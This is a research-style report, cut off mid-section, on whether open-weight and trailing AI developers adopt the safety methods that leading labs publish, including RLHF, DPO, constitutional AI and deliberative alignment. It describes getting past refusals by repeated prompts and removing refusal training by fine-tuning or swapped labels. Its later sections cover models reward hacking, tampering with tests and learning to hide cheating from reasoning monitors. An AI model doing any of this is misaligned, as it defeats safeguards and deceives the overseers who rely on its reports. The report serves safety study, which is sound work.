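# Do less careful AI developers adopt the safety techniques that leading labs publish?

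## What it means to take up a published safety technique

AI safety techniques are methods for making an AI model, or a service that runs on one, less likely to cause harm. Some train models to refuse dangerous requests, some screen what users type, and others keep hazardous material out of the training data. The companies with the strongest models, chiefly OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, publish many of these methods as papers, code or free software, and other developers may copy them. Some of these developers take fewer precautions than the leaders, and their models are now only months behind. How much protection publication provides depends on which methods they adopt and whether those methods still work once adopted.

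### How developers build a model, and where safeguards enter

A large language model produces text by repeatedly predicting the next small piece. Its behaviour depends on billions of numbers, called weights or parameters, which training adjusts. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), an evidence survey that governments initiated at the 2023 AI Safety Summit, describes the stages of developing a model. Developers can add safeguards at nearly every stage.

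Developers first collect text from across the internet, remove duplicates, and may also remove harmful content or passages that contain dangerous knowledge. They then pretrain the model on this text for weeks or months, using tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips to adjust its weights until they capture patterns in the text. The resulting base model holds a great deal of information, but developers have not yet trained it to answer questions helpfully or decline dangerous ones.

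In post-training, developers train the base model further on chosen examples, rewarding the answers people prefer and penalising the ones they do not. Refusal training, which teaches a model to decline harmful requests, is one form of this. A developer can also shorten the work by distillation, training a "student" model on the answers of a stronger "teacher". Bengio and colleagues report that some researchers have produced highly capable models this way from as few as 1,000 examples. This is one reason followers can keep up so cheaply.

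At deployment, the company connects the model to a chat window, web search and other tools. It can add a guard model, a separate classifier that blocks harmful prompts and answers. While the service runs, the company can also watch for misuse, close accounts and fix weaknesses as people find them.

These last safeguards work only for a company that controls access. Users can reach a closed model only through its developer's service or licensed hosts, whereas anyone can download, run and modify the weights of an open-weight model. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, published by the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) in July 2026, says that open weights bring real benefits because people can run the model privately, adapt it, and study it in ways that closed models do not allow. It also says that the developer permanently loses the ability to monitor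 use, improve the safeguards on copies already in circulation, or withdraw the model.

A developer can first offer a model only as a hosted service and later release its weights. Willison (2026) records in *Introducing Kimi K3.1 Pro* that the Chinese company Moonshot launched the model on 23 October 2026 only as a service running on its own servers, and promised the weights by 4 November. For those twelve days Moonshot could have filtered every request. It can still filter requests to its own service, but anyone with the hardware can now run the model elsewhere.

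### The five steps of uptake

Adopting a published safety method takes five steps, and a lab can stop at any of them, so a lab that mentions a method has not necessarily adopted it.

A technique is *published* when outsiders can learn how it works. Open-weight developers can't use some published techniques. A developer that has given its weights away has no accounts, so it can't monitor accounts and ban abusers as closed labs do, however fully those labs describe their methods.

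A published safety technique is *usable* when another developer could apply it with the staff and budget it has and the way it releases models. Data filtering is usable for an open-weight lab that does its own pretraining, because the effect is in the weights and every copy has it. If such a lab could filter out instructions for making pathogens but trains on them anyway, the technique is usable but the lab has not taken it up. The lab may have reasons, since filtering takes work and a crude filter also removes useful biology.

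A published safety technique is *adopted* when a developer applies it to a model that people use. Adoption can be superficial. AISI found that DeepSeek V4-Pro, a Chinese open-weight model, occasionally refused to carry out hacking tasks in its tests, so it had presumably received some refusal training. The testers got past the refusals by repeating the request a few times.

A technique is *effective* when it holds up against people who try to get around it. Refusal training done well can reach this step but go no further, because anyone who has the model's weights can often undo it by fine-tuning. Here, that means training the finished model a little more on a small set of examples of compliance.

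A safeguard is *lasting* when it survives tampering and the developer keeps it in the next release. A filter on a company's own servers can meet this standard because users cannot touch it, but it lasts only as long as the company pays to run it and keeps it up to date. The standard is much harder to meet for open weights, because the safeguard has to survive changes made by anyone who downloads the model.

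The same method can reach different stages of uptake at different developers. For example, refusal training may be effective on a closed service but adopted without being effective in an open-weight model built from the same recipe.

### Two senses of "behind"

A developer can trail in capability, by having weaker models, or in care, by taking fewer precautions. The two often go together, and people tend to treat them as one thing, but some developers trail in only one.

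In mid-2025, Elon Musk's AI company, xAI, was level with the leading labs on capability, but outside raters of company safety practice placed it well below them. The research group Epoch AI combines many benchmarks into one score, the Epoch Capabilities Index. xAI's Grok 4, released in July 2025, scored 147.4. OpenAI's o3 scored 147.3 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro 146.7, and both had come out within the previous three months. Given the uncertainty in such scores, the three models were tied. GPT-5 moved ahead a month later with 150.0.

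Apertus, by contrast, comes from Swiss public universities and is far less capable than the strongest existing models. Yet its makers filtered toxic text and personal data out of the training material and documented how they built the model, and Bengio and colleagues cite it as an example of a highly transparent project. Transparency is only part of care, but most developers of stronger models are not that transparent.

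A laggard is a developer that takes less care over safety, however capable its models are. A fast follower is a developer that matches the leading models within months, often by reusing published methods. The title of The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn't* covers both ideas, though "caught" slightly overstates the case, since a gap of some months remains.

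### Who the developers are

The largest group is Chinese. DeepSeek, Alibaba (which makes Qwen), Z.ai (also called Zhipu, which makes GLM), Moonshot (which makes Kimi) and MiniMax all release open weights. In *The ATOM Report*, Lambert and Brand (2026) count 1.15 billion downloads of Chinese open models by March 2026, compared with 723 million for American models and 163 million for European ones. Of the Chinese downloads, 942 million were of Qwen.

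The main European developer is Mistral, in France. Meta led the field with its open Llama models until Alibaba's Qwen models overtook them in September 2025. In April 2026 Meta released Muse Spark, which is available only through its own service. Alibaba also keeps some of its strongest Qwen models closed. The field also includes smaller national champions, the firms and institutes that a country hopes will build a model of its own, such as LG in South Korea and Cohere in Canada.

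Whether a model is open-weight doesn't reliably show how careful its developer is. OpenAI and Google release open-weight models too (gpt-oss and Gemma), and xAI's Grok 4 is closed.

Finally, some people and companies train no model from scratch. Some fine-tune an existing model and post the result on Hugging Face, the main site for sharing weights. In February 2026, 69% of new modified models there descended from Qwen, so Alibaba's decision to build a safeguard into Qwen or leave it out affects many models that other people release. Others, such as Fireworks and Together, run other developers' open-weight models on their own servers and sell access. These hosts matter to uptake because they control access to the copies they run. A host can put a guard model in front of DeepSeek's weights, which DeepSeek can no longer do for copies that others run.

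### How short the lag is, and why that matters

In *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, the machine-learning researcher Raschka (2026) counted the days since a publicly available closed model first matched the score of each major open-weight model. On 3 December 2026 the best open-weight model was Kimi K3.1 Pro, which scored 337 on an index that tracks progress over time. Claude Fable 5.1, a closed Anthropic model, had reached that score 93 days earlier, and its successor, Fable 5.2, led with 368. The best American open-weight model, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind the closed models.

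These figures change constantly. Kimi's lag was 64 days when its weights came out, and it grew to 93 only because 29 more days passed. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*, a running list of its findings, shows an average lag of about three months in October 2025 and four in May 2026, so the gap has held fairly steady.

In cybersecurity the lag is longer. *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* (Barry, Epoch AI, 16 October 2026) reported that Z.ai's GLM-5.3, the strongest open-weight model at hacking tasks, performed at the level closed models had reached six to seven months earlier. In July, AISI estimated the lag at four to seven months, down from six to ten through most of 2025. The two groups used different tests, so their figures don't show that the gap shrank and then grew. AISI also warned that its result did not predict whether open models would match the unusually large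 jumps that two closed models, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5, had made in April. CAISI, the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, judged GLM-5.2 "significantly less capable than the strongest closed U.S. models", though probably the best open-weight model at hacking when it came out.

All of these measurements start from models that outsiders can test. Labs may have reached the same scores earlier with private models, so the gap to the best existing models is probably larger.

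The history of Mythos Preview shows why a lag of this size makes uptake important. It was the first model that could build sophisticated cyberattacks from start to finish on its own, and Anthropic at first gave it only to trusted defenders, who found more than 10,000 vulnerabilities in critical software. Five months later, Z.ai had released the weights of GLM-5.3, which had similar abilities. In *GLM-5.3 and the Spread of Advanced Cyber Capabilities*, Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026) got past its safeguards in 64% to 100% of simulated attempts, using simple techniques that failed against safeguarded Claude models. They work for Anthropic, which competes with Z.ai, so the comparison calls for some caution. But AISI, which has no such stake, also found that safeguards barely hindered its tests of GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro.

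Anthropic's caution thus gave defenders about five months. After that, safety depended on how much they had repaired and on what safeguards Z.ai had adopted. Followers therefore have only a few months to adopt a newly published safety technique before their own models can do what it was meant to guard against. Their models are also cheap to use. AISI estimated that one long simulated attack cost roughly $85 with Claude Opus 4.5 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro.

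How much harm follows from poor uptake is disputed. In early autumn, Nathan Lambert, co-author of *The ATOM Report*, argued that the world would have been more or less fine had Mythos leaked, because attacks would have sped up without a sudden jump in risk. Weeks after GLM-5.3's release there was little public sign of disaster, but a wave of critical vulnerability disclosures followed in October. *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?* (Lambert, 2026) largely keeps to the argument but admits that he is nervous about it. Lambert also argues that a working exploit is only one step in an attack. Epoch AI's staff had used GLM-5.3 to turn Firefox security fixes that were public, but had not yet reached users, into working exploits for six releases at about $1,000 each. A criminal would still have to lure people to a malicious website. This makes poor uptake less serious, but it still matters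 because faster attacks also do damage and better safeguards could slow them.

### What counts as evidence of uptake

Researchers can learn about adoption from what developers disclose, how models behave in tests, and what deployers run, but each source misses something different.

Developers disclose their methods in technical reports, the model cards that accompany a release, and published safety policies. Outsiders cannot observe training, so these disclosures are their only evidence of what developers did during it. If a lab does not mention filtering its data, outsiders cannot tell whether it did. Bengio and colleagues find that the public knows little about how developers safeguard most of the advanced models, partly because companies protect trade secrets. Disclosures can also make a lab look more careful than it is, since any lab can write a sentence about "extensive safety training."

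Tests can show whether a model gives a dangerous answer, but they reveal little about why. A model that complies may have had no refusal training, or the training may have been done badly. A model may also refuse because it was distilled from a closed model that does, without any safety work by its own developer. Tests of the weights alone leave out any filter that a host adds. Models also distinguish tests from real use more often than they used to, so good behaviour in tests may not carry over.

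Evidence about deployers best reflects what users encounter, but it is the scarcest. Download counts are the usual substitute. Lambert and Brand point out that automated software inflates these counts, while a company that downloads a model once and serves it to millions of people is counted only once. Traffic can give a different ranking. On OpenRouter, a service that passes requests to many models, DeepSeek and the phone maker Xiaomi together handled more than half of the open-model traffic in January 2026, although Qwen had far more downloads than either. Neither downloads nor traffic show whether a guard model was running alongside the model or whether someone had removed the model's refusals.

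## Preference training and how it spread

Developers usually rely on preference training to teach a model to refuse dangerous requests. In this method, the model learns from judgments of which of two answers is better. Researchers at OpenAI and DeepMind published it in 2017 as a way to get AI systems to do what people want. By 2025 all the leading Chinese open-weight labs were using methods derived from it, so by number of adopters it is the most successful published safety technique. But those labs adopted it mainly because it makes models more useful, and some disclose little or nothing about using it to make models safer.

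### How RLHF works

The first widely used form of preference training was reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF. People can often pick the better of two answers even when they couldn't state a rule for what makes an answer good, and RLHF uses those choices to train the model.

The developer starts with a model that has already learned from example answers. The model writes two or more answers to the same prompt, and paid reviewers choose the one they prefer, guided by the developer's instructions on what makes an answer better. Suppose someone asks how to get rid of a wasps' nest, and one answer recommends petrol and a match while the other recommends a pest controller. Reviewers told to put harmlessness first will choose the pest controller, but those told to put quick, practical answers first may not.

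Nobody could afford to have people judge every answer a model will write, so the developer next trains a reward model to predict their judgments. This is usually a copy of the language model that outputs a single score instead of text. The scores connect to the reviewers' choices through a formula that the statisticians Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952 for ranking competitors from paired contests:

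P(A preferred to B) = exp(r(A)) / (exp(r(A)) + exp(r(B))) = σ(r(A) − r(B))

Here r(A) and r(B) are the scores of the two answers, and σ is the sigmoid function, σ(x) = 1 / (1 + exp(−x)), which turns any number into a probability. The prediction depends only on the gap between the scores. If the scores are equal, the formula predicts that reviewers will split evenly. If A is one point ahead, it predicts that 73% will prefer A, and if A is three points ahead, 95%. Training adjusts the reward model until these predictions fit the choices reviewers made.

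The last stage is the reinforcement learning. The language model answers a large number of new prompts, the reward model scores the answers, and the training algorithm makes high-scoring answers more likely. Left to itself this goes wrong, because the reward model has seen a limited set of comparisons and its scores become unreliable for text unlike anything in that set. The language model would drift towards strange or padded answers that score well and read badly. The developer therefore subtracts a penalty for drifting away from the starting model, and trains the model to maximise

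average of [ r(y) − β × log( p(y) / q(y) ) ]

where y is an answer, p(y) is the probability that the model in training gives it, and q(y) is the probability that the starting model gave it. The number β sets how strict the penalty is. With β at 0.1, an answer that has become about 7.4 times more likely than it was at the start has a log-ratio of 2 and loses 0.2 points of reward. It has to be good enough to earn that back.

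### How DPO removes the reward model

All this is awkward to run because the usual algorithm, proximal policy optimisation (PPO), needs four large networks running at once: the model in training, a frozen copy of the starting model, the reward model, and another network that estimates how much reward to expect. In May 2023 Rafael Rafailov and colleagues at Stanford University published a simpler method, direct preference optimisation (DPO), which needs only the model in training and the frozen copy.

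Their argument starts from the penalised objective above. For any reward r, mathematicians can write down exactly which model would maximise it:

p(y) = q(y) × exp( r(y) / β ) / Z

This is the starting model with its probabilities shifted towards high-reward answers, and Z is whatever constant makes the probabilities for a given prompt add up to 1. Solving for the reward gives

r(y) = β × log( p(y) / q(y) ) + β × log Z

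So every model of this kind has a reward function hidden inside it. Nobody can calculate Z, since that would mean adding up every possible answer to the prompt. But the Bradley-Terry formula uses only the difference between two rewards, and Z is the same for both answers, so it cancels. Rafailov and colleagues put the difference into the formula and trained the language model directly on the reviewers' choices, with this loss (the number that training tries to make small):

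loss = −log σ( β × [ log( p(chosen) / q(chosen) ) − log( p(rejected) / q(rejected) ) ] )

In an example where β is 0.1, training has made the chosen answer in a pair more likely, with a log-ratio of +2, and the rejected one less likely, with a log-ratio of −1. The difference is 3, and multiplying by β gives 0.3. The sigmoid of 0.3 is 0.574, and the loss is minus the logarithm of that, about 0.55. Before training, both log-ratios were 0 and the loss was 0.69, so the model has made some progress. If it had moved the wrong way, with −1 for the chosen answer and +2 for the rejected one, the loss would be 0.85.

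The example also shows that DPO can make the preferred answer less likely, as long as the other one falls further, because log-ratios of −1 and −4 differ by 3 as well and produce the same loss. And DPO learns from a fixed file of answers, whereas RLHF scores the model on what it currently writes. A small team can tolerate these drawbacks. DPO is an ordinary training run on pairs of text, and anyone who can fine-tune a model can do it.

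### From simulated robots to free code

In the 2017 paper, Paul Christiano, then at OpenAI, and colleagues there and at DeepMind trained simulated robots and programs that played Atari games, not chatbots. They showed people pairs of short video clips and asked which was better. A simulated one-legged robot learned to do backflips this way, a task for which it is hard to write a scoring rule. It needed about 900 comparisons, which took one person less than an hour. An OpenAI team finished a first version of the method for language models in 2019.

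InstructGPT, which OpenAI published in early 2022, made the method commercially interesting because it produced a model that people preferred with little extra computing. Ouyang and colleagues employed about 40 contractors to write example answers and rank the model's own. Reviewers preferred the answers of an InstructGPT model with 1.3 billion parameters to those of the original GPT-3, which had 175 billion. For the largest version, the reinforcement learning and the earlier training on examples together took less than 2% of the computing that OpenAI had used to pretrain GPT-3.

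While collecting training data for InstructGPT, OpenAI asked its contractors to put helpfulness to the user first. It prioritized truthfulness and harmlessness only in the final evaluation. InstructGPT wrote less toxic text than GPT-3 when told to be respectful, but it wrote more when told to be toxic because it was better at following instructions.

Meta brought the method to open-weight models with Llama 2 in July 2023 and kept its safety purpose. It collected over a million comparisons and trained two reward models, one for helpfulness and one for safety. Training used the safety score instead of the helpfulness score when a prompt came from a set designed to draw out dangerous answers or when the safety score fell below a threshold. Anyone could download the model and read in some detail how Meta had made it.

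After that, using the method no longer required a company of Meta's size. Hugging Face already maintained TRL, a free library for reinforcement learning on language models, and added DPO to it within months of the Stanford paper. In October 2023 its researchers used DPO to make Zephyr, a chat model, from Mistral 7B, a small French open-weight model. Mistral 7B was the popular base at the time. Lambert and Brand find that in January 2024, 58% of new modified models on Hugging Face were built on European models, which then meant Mistral's. The Zephyr team used UltraFeedback, a public set of some 64,000 prompts for which GPT-4 had graded four answers each, instead of hiring reviewers. They treated the best-graded answer as the chosen one and finished training in a few hours on 16 graphics chips.

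Zephyr was also an early case of a developer adopting the algorithm but deliberately leaving out the safety part. Its makers removed the refusals and moralising that their data had inherited from other companies' models, after finding that this raised the model's score on a popular chat benchmark. They warned on the model's page that it would probably produce problematic text if asked.

The Allen Institute for AI, a non-profit research lab in Seattle, took the opposite approach with its Tülu models. Tülu 2, released in late 2023, showed that DPO works on a 70-billion-parameter model. Tülu 3, released in 2024, came with its code and training data, including examples that teach a model which requests to refuse. In *The Evolution of Frontier Model Evaluation*, Lambert recalls that his team trained Tülu 3 in the summer of 2024 and measured it on knowledge, reasoning, mathematics, code, instruction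 following and safety. He describes the whole field then as moving from chat alone to a list of skills that included safety. A developer who is short of time can drop safety from such a list. Lambert's team also found that UltraFeedback overlapped with TruthfulQA, a standard test of truthfulness, so some models trained on that free data had inflated scores on the test.

### What the open-weight labs adopted

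The Chinese labs adopted DPO and then largely returned to reinforcement learning. DeepSeek used DPO for its first chat models in January 2024. Alibaba used it for Qwen2.5 late that year, on about 150,000 pairs of answers, and followed it with a round of reinforcement learning. By then DeepSeek had published GRPO (group relative policy optimisation), which is simpler to run than PPO. The model writes a group of answers to one prompt, and GRPO compares each answer's reward with the group's average, so it doesn't need PPO's extra network for estimating expected reward.

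GRPO became famous for training models without human feedback. In mathematics or programming, a short program can check whether an answer is right, so the developer can reward correct answers directly. DeepSeek trained R1, its first well-known reasoning model, largely in this way. In reports since then, developers tend to describe combining a lot of reinforcement learning on checkable tasks with a smaller amount of preference training for open-ended questions, which a program can't check. Safety training would normally be part of the preference training.

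| Model and report date | Method | What the preference part rewards | Safety data in the training account |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1, January 2025 | GRPO, with program-checked rewards and later reward models | Helpfulness and harmlessness | Yes, with rough numbers |
| Qwen3, May 2025 | GRPO, plus distillation into smaller models | Helpfulness, engagement and style | None among the stated aims |
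| Kimi K2, July 2025 | Moonshot's own algorithm, with the model judging pairs of its own answers | Helpfulness, creativity, depth of reasoning, factual accuracy and safety | Yes, method described, no numbers |
| GLM-4.5, August 2025 | Reinforcement learning on feedback from rules, people and AI judges | Instruction following, safety and accuracy, among others | Yes, as one criterion, no numbers |
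| Kimi K2.5, February 2026 | The Kimi K2 algorithm with changes, plus separate judge models | Helpfulness, relevance, level of detail, looks and instruction following | None named in the post-training account |

DeepSeek gives the most usable figures. The longer version of its R1 paper, from September 2025, describes about 66,000 questions on helpfulness and 12,000 on harmlessness, with a separate reward model for each. Z.ai discloses that the reviewers who compared answers for GLM-4.5 considered safety along with instruction following and factual correctness. It doesn't disclose how often safety decided a comparison, or whether many of the prompts were dangerous requests. If few were, safety would seldom have made a difference.

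Moonshot's account of Kimi K2 contains the most detailed recipe. Staff wrote starting prompts in risk categories such as violence, fraud and discrimination. A second model repeatedly rewrote them into disguised versions, such as role-play or an academic question, to trick Kimi into answering. A third model judged each attempt a success or a failure. This is a serious technique that resembles how leading labs test their own models by attacking them. But Moonshot doesn't disclose how many prompts it used, or whether it trained Kimi against helping with biological weapons or hacking.

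For ordinary preferences, Kimi K2 compares pairs of its own answers against a written list of criteria, and those comparisons serve as the reward. The model was first taught to judge using a mixture of Moonshot's own preference data and public datasets. Data released by other projects thus helped shape what one of the strongest open-weight models of 2025 was trained to prefer.

*Kimi K2.5* (2026) describes how Moonshot trained its next large model. The training keeps the drift penalty, but the penalty now measures drift from the model's previous version and grows with the square of the log-ratio. The algorithm also ignores any piece of text whose probability has moved too far. Judge models, which Moonshot calls generative reward models, grade conversation, coding and search. Moonshot's list of the qualities they grade includes helpfulness and visual appeal but not safety. The company may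 have kept the safety training it built for K2 and not repeated the description. K2.5 also started from the K2 base model and learned from answers that K2 wrote, so it could have picked up K2's refusals without any new safety work. Outsiders therefore can't tell whether anyone did safety training for K2.5 in particular.

The same goes for Alibaba. For Qwen2.5, it listed harmlessness among the qualities its reward model judged. For Qwen3, it said preference training was meant to improve helpfulness, engagement and style, for a more natural and satisfying experience. It also labelled its pretraining text for safety, among other properties, and used the labels to filter and mix the text, but it doesn't disclose how much the safety label counted. A fuller account would matter most in the Qwen3 report, because more modified models are based on Qwen than on any other family.

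The trend continues in the most recent generation of models. In its abstract for *Kimi K3* (2026), a model with 2.8 trillion parameters, Moonshot presents reinforcement learning as the highlight of post-training. These labs have the algorithm, whether or not they have adopted the leaders' other techniques.

### The algorithm and its purpose

RLHF and DPO train a model to prefer whichever answers the developer labels "chosen", whether or not those answers are safe. If someone takes pairs in which the refusal is the chosen answer and swaps the labels, the same free code will train the model to comply. A lab can therefore adopt preference training in full without making its model any safer.

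Every lab in the table has used comparisons and an algorithm to shape its model. Adopting preference training for safety also requires a lab to collect dangerous prompts, decide which answers it wants to them, and give those judgments enough weight to change how the model behaves. Published evidence indicates that DeepSeek, Moonshot (for K2) and Z.ai did at least some of this, but such evidence is missing for Qwen3 and Kimi K2.5. Whether the resulting refusals hold up under testing is a separate question.

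Training a model to follow instructions pays for itself, since users notice the improvement and it raises scores on the benchmarks on which labs compete. Training it to refuse dangerous requests costs money, because people have to write the dangerous prompts and debate borderline cases. It can also make the product slightly worse, because the model will sometimes refuse harmless questions too. The Zephyr team gained benchmark points by removing the safety part of the training.

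A lab's use of safety training is also weak evidence that it uses other safeguards. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (2026) checks the documents that accompany popular open-weight models for five measures suited to open weights, such as removing hazardous training data and testing whether safeguards survive tampering. It found no mention of any of the five for DeepSeek-R1 or GLM-4.5, although the developers of both models included harmlessness in their preference training. A likely reason is that these labs were already running preference training for commercial purposes, so adding some safety data was easy, while each of the other measures would have been a separate project with no product benefit.

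### Did publishing RLHF help safety?

If the useful part of RLHF spreads easily and the safety part spreads unevenly, publishing RLHF may have helped AI companies more than it helped safety. People who worry about AI risk have argued about this since ChatGPT appeared in late 2022. Christiano, who ran OpenAI's language-model alignment work until he left in early 2021, defended the research in *Thoughts on the impact of RLHF research* (2023), and critics replied in the comments.

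He defends the work mainly as research. He argues that safety researchers can't make much progress on hard problems until someone has put basic solutions into practice and seen where they fail. More ambitious proposals use the same parts as RLHF. In debate, for example, two AI systems argue in front of a human judge, and the developer still needs a way to train a model on an expensive human verdict. Building RLHF also gave people practical experience, where earlier discussion had been mostly theoretical. It also made it easier for researchers to produce and study realistic examples of an AI system misleading its overseers.

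Christiano also thinks RLHF did little harm by speeding up AI. When he wrote, he judged that it didn't matter much to companies' income, because a model trained only to imitate good answers does nearly as well, and that commercial labs would have developed it anyway as it came to matter more. He also argues that holding back methods that make AI do what people want is a bad way to slow AI down. He compares it to opposing improvements to the tax code so that taxes stay painful and people keep objecting to them. It might also backfire, because the public would underestimate what models could do and then face a more sudden change. He estimated that his own work contributed a few tenths of a percent of AI progress in 2017–2020, which would bring powerful AI closer by a few days.

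Oliver Habryka, who runs the forum LessWrong, thought this far too low. He argued that RLHF was almost the only difference between GPT-3 and ChatGPT, and that ChatGPT had set off a race between Google and Microsoft. He estimated the effect at around $10 billion of extra investment in AI. He also doubted that others would soon have done the same work, because the only other lab to set up an RLHF system between GPT-3 and ChatGPT was Anthropic, where many of the same people worked. He believed RLHF had solved the problem that sank earlier chatbots, which was that they said outrageous things.

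Much of the disagreement was about how much better RLHF is than plain imitation. Two OpenAI models allowed a rough comparison. OpenAI had trained text-davinci-002 on the answers that reviewers rated highest, and its successor, text-davinci-003, with a reward model and reinforcement learning. Christiano saw a real but modest difference between them, and credited ChatGPT's success to its free and convenient chat window and to a public that hadn't noticed how good the models already were. Other commenters noted that OpenAI may also have changed the underlying model or its data, so the training method may not explain the whole difference. Habryka later pointed to Microsoft's Bing chatbot, which insulted and threatened users in February 2023 and which, according to an informed guess, Microsoft had trained without RLHF. That would make RLHF the difference between a viable product and an embarrassing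 one. Another commenter replied that Microsoft had probably done the simpler training badly, since older models trained without RLHF didn't show the same faults.

Habryka and Christiano disagreed less once they compared numbers. Habryka estimated total AI investment in 2023 at $200–500 billion, and Christiano accepted that ChatGPT had added 2–5% to it. Christiano thought that skipping the ChatGPT release would have delayed general human-level AI by one to four weeks. Habryka estimated eight to sixteen weeks, because he believed the new money was going unusually directly towards building it. He was more troubled by the number of companies entering the field, which he expected to make regulation harder.

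Another critic argued that if commercial labs would have developed RLHF anyway, the safety researchers who developed it achieved nothing, and if the labs wouldn't have, those researchers sped up dangerous technology. Christiano replied that doing something earlier and in a cleaner form matters even if it would have happened eventually, and that a harmful side effect has to be weighed against the benefits before anyone can call the overall effect negative. Both replies are sound, but they don't include that weighing.

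Another worry was that RLHF hides problems, because it trains a model to avoid behaviour that looks bad to reviewers, and some bad behaviour looks fine to them. Christiano accepts this, but points out that researchers can still train models without RLHF when they want to study the underlying faults. That answer works for a lab with a research team. A follower that downloads TRL and tunes a model until it sounds polite is unlikely to train a second version to look for faults that the tuning may have hidden.

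The spread of preference training through open-weight labs since 2023 gives some support to each side. Companies with little stake in the safety debate adopted it quickly and kept improving it for their own purposes, which fits Christiano's view that commercial demand would have produced it sooner or later. Their speed doesn't show how much later, because they were copying a published method, which is much faster than inventing one. Habryka's concern about the number of competitors looks stronger now than it did in early 2023, because free preference-training code is one of the things that let a small team turn a raw model into a usable product.

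The benefits Christiano claimed went mostly to researchers, who gained a working method to study and improve. His argument didn't depend on careless developers becoming safer by copying it. Judging by the reports above, some did become a little safer that way, to the extent that they chose to include safety in the comparisons.

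## Newer alignment methods and who has picked them up

Since late 2022 the leading labs have published ways to replace some of the human judges in preference training with written rules, and ways to stop models from earning rewards they don't deserve. They have also released free tools for checking how a finished model behaves. Competitors seem to copy the methods that improve their products and leave the rest, though there is much more evidence about some methods than others.

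### Training on written principles

Constitutional AI, which Anthropic published in December 2022, uses a list of written principles in place of human judgments about whether answers are harmful. The model first answers a dangerous request. The developer then shows it one of the principles and asks it to criticise and rewrite its answer. For example, a model that had recommended petrol for a wasps' nest would have to point out the fire risk and suggest something safer. The developer fine-tunes the model on the rewritten answers. Next, the model writes pairs of answers, and another model picks the one in each pair that better fits a principle. The developer trains a reward model on those choices and then uses reinforcement learning, as in RLHF. Anthropic still used human judgments for helpfulness.

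Two of the largest Chinese developers have described using the method. According to its July 2024 report on Qwen2, Alibaba had models write answers that followed a set of principles on safety and values and answers that broke them, then trained on both. DeepSeek reported in December 2024 that it had used constitutional AI for DeepSeek-V3 on questions whose answers a program can't check, with the model's own votes as the feedback. It reported a gain in subjective evaluations, where judges rate how good an answer is, not in safety.

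Cost probably explains much of the uptake of constitutional AI, since having a model judge responses is far cheaper than paying contractors to do it. Like DPO, the method works for any values, and the developer specifies them in written principles. When Hugging Face published a free recipe for it in early 2024, it trained one model on Anthropic's principles and another to joke like xAI's Grok.

### Reasoning over a safety policy

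OpenAI's deliberative alignment, published in December 2024, is a method for training reasoning models, which write out their thinking before they answer. OpenAI gives a model without safety training a prompt and the relevant part of the safety policy, and has it reason about the policy before answering. A judge model with access to the policy selects the good examples. OpenAI then removes the policy from the prompts and fine-tunes the model on these examples, so the model has to memorize the rules. In the reinforcement learning that follows, OpenAI gives the judge only the answer, because rewarding the reasoning could teach the model to write reasoning that merely looks good.

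OpenAI found that models trained this way resisted disguised dangerous requests better and also refused fewer harmless ones, which a product team would welcome. The company used the method on its open-weight gpt-oss models in August 2025. Other developers can apply it with little training data. STAR-1, a 2025 academic project, fine-tuned open reasoning models on 1,000 examples of reasoning about safety policies, which raised their safety scores by about 40% on average and lowered their reasoning scores by about 1%.

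The technique is usable, but it is unclear whether any of the large Chinese developers, Mistral, Meta or xAI has adopted it. Open-weight reasoning models show their thinking, so outsiders could look for ones that recite a policy before they refuse. That would be weak evidence, because a model could pick up the habit by distillation from gpt-oss.

### Publishing the intended behaviour

Both methods need a document that sets out how the model should behave, which a developer can publish or keep private. OpenAI first published its Model Spec in May 2024 and later put it in the public domain. In January 2026, Anthropic released a much longer constitution for its Claude models, also in the public domain, so any competitor could copy either document word for word.

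As far as the evidence shows, the followers have stopped short of publishing full specifications. Alibaba described its Qwen2 principles without printing them. In May 2025 xAI began posting Grok's system prompts, the standing instructions it adds to every conversation, after Grok had inserted claims about "white genocide" in South Africa into unrelated answers. The prompts show what xAI tells Grok today but not what it trained Grok to do, and xAI can change them at any time. Publishing a full specification brings a lab little commercial benefit and gives critics a standard to hold it to.

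### Stopping models from gaming their rewards

A model reward hacks when it scores well without doing what the developer wanted. For example, a coding model rewarded for passing tests may look up the solution online or tamper with the tests. *The State of Reward Hacking in AI* (Rogero, 2026) explains that this behavior grows because training reinforces cheating when it succeeds. The review was written for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a non-profit that warns of extinction from advanced AI.

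Labs that rely heavily on reinforcement learning run into reward hacking whether or not they care about safety. Kunvar Thaman's *Reward Hacking Benchmark* (2026) compared two DeepSeek models with the same base. DeepSeek-V3, which learned mainly from examples, hacked at a rate of about 0.6%, while R1-Zero, which was trained with reinforcement learning directly from the base model, hacked at 13.9%. The rest of their post-training also differed, so the comparison doesn't isolate the cause, but OpenAI's and Google's models showed the same pattern.

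Asking a model not to cheat does little to stop it. In a 2025 test by the evaluator METR, which Rogero reproduces, a model cheated 80% of the time both with the original prompt and with "Please do not cheat" added. When METR asked it to use only the methods the task's designer probably intended, it cheated 95% of the time.

#### What the leading labs published

In March 2025 Bowen Baker and colleagues at OpenAI showed that one model could catch another cheating by reading its reasoning. They also found that when they penalised the monitored model for reasoning about cheating, it could learn to hide its intentions and go on cheating.

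In November 2025 Anthropic reported that a model that learned to cheat on coding tasks also became more likely to deceive people and sabotage safety research. Ordinary RLHF removed this behaviour from chats, but it persisted in more complex tasks where the model acted on its own. A follower that has adopted only chat-style preference training would be exposed to the same problem. The finding may depend on the set-up, since Anthropic had also trained the model on specially written documents. *Reward Hacking Without Egregious Misalignment in an RL-Only Setting* describes a model trained only with reinforcement learning that hacked without the severe side effects.

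Three remedies worked for Anthropic: preventing the cheating, making safety training more varied, and inoculation prompting. Inoculation prompting means telling the model during training that cheating is acceptable. The model still cheats, but it is following instructions, so it doesn't learn to be the kind of system that breaks rules. Even crude prompts can work. *How hard is it to inoculate against misalignment*, by a co-author of earlier work on the technique, notes that adding "You are a malicious evil assistant" to the training prompts had significantly reduced bad behaviour afterwards.

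#### What the followers did

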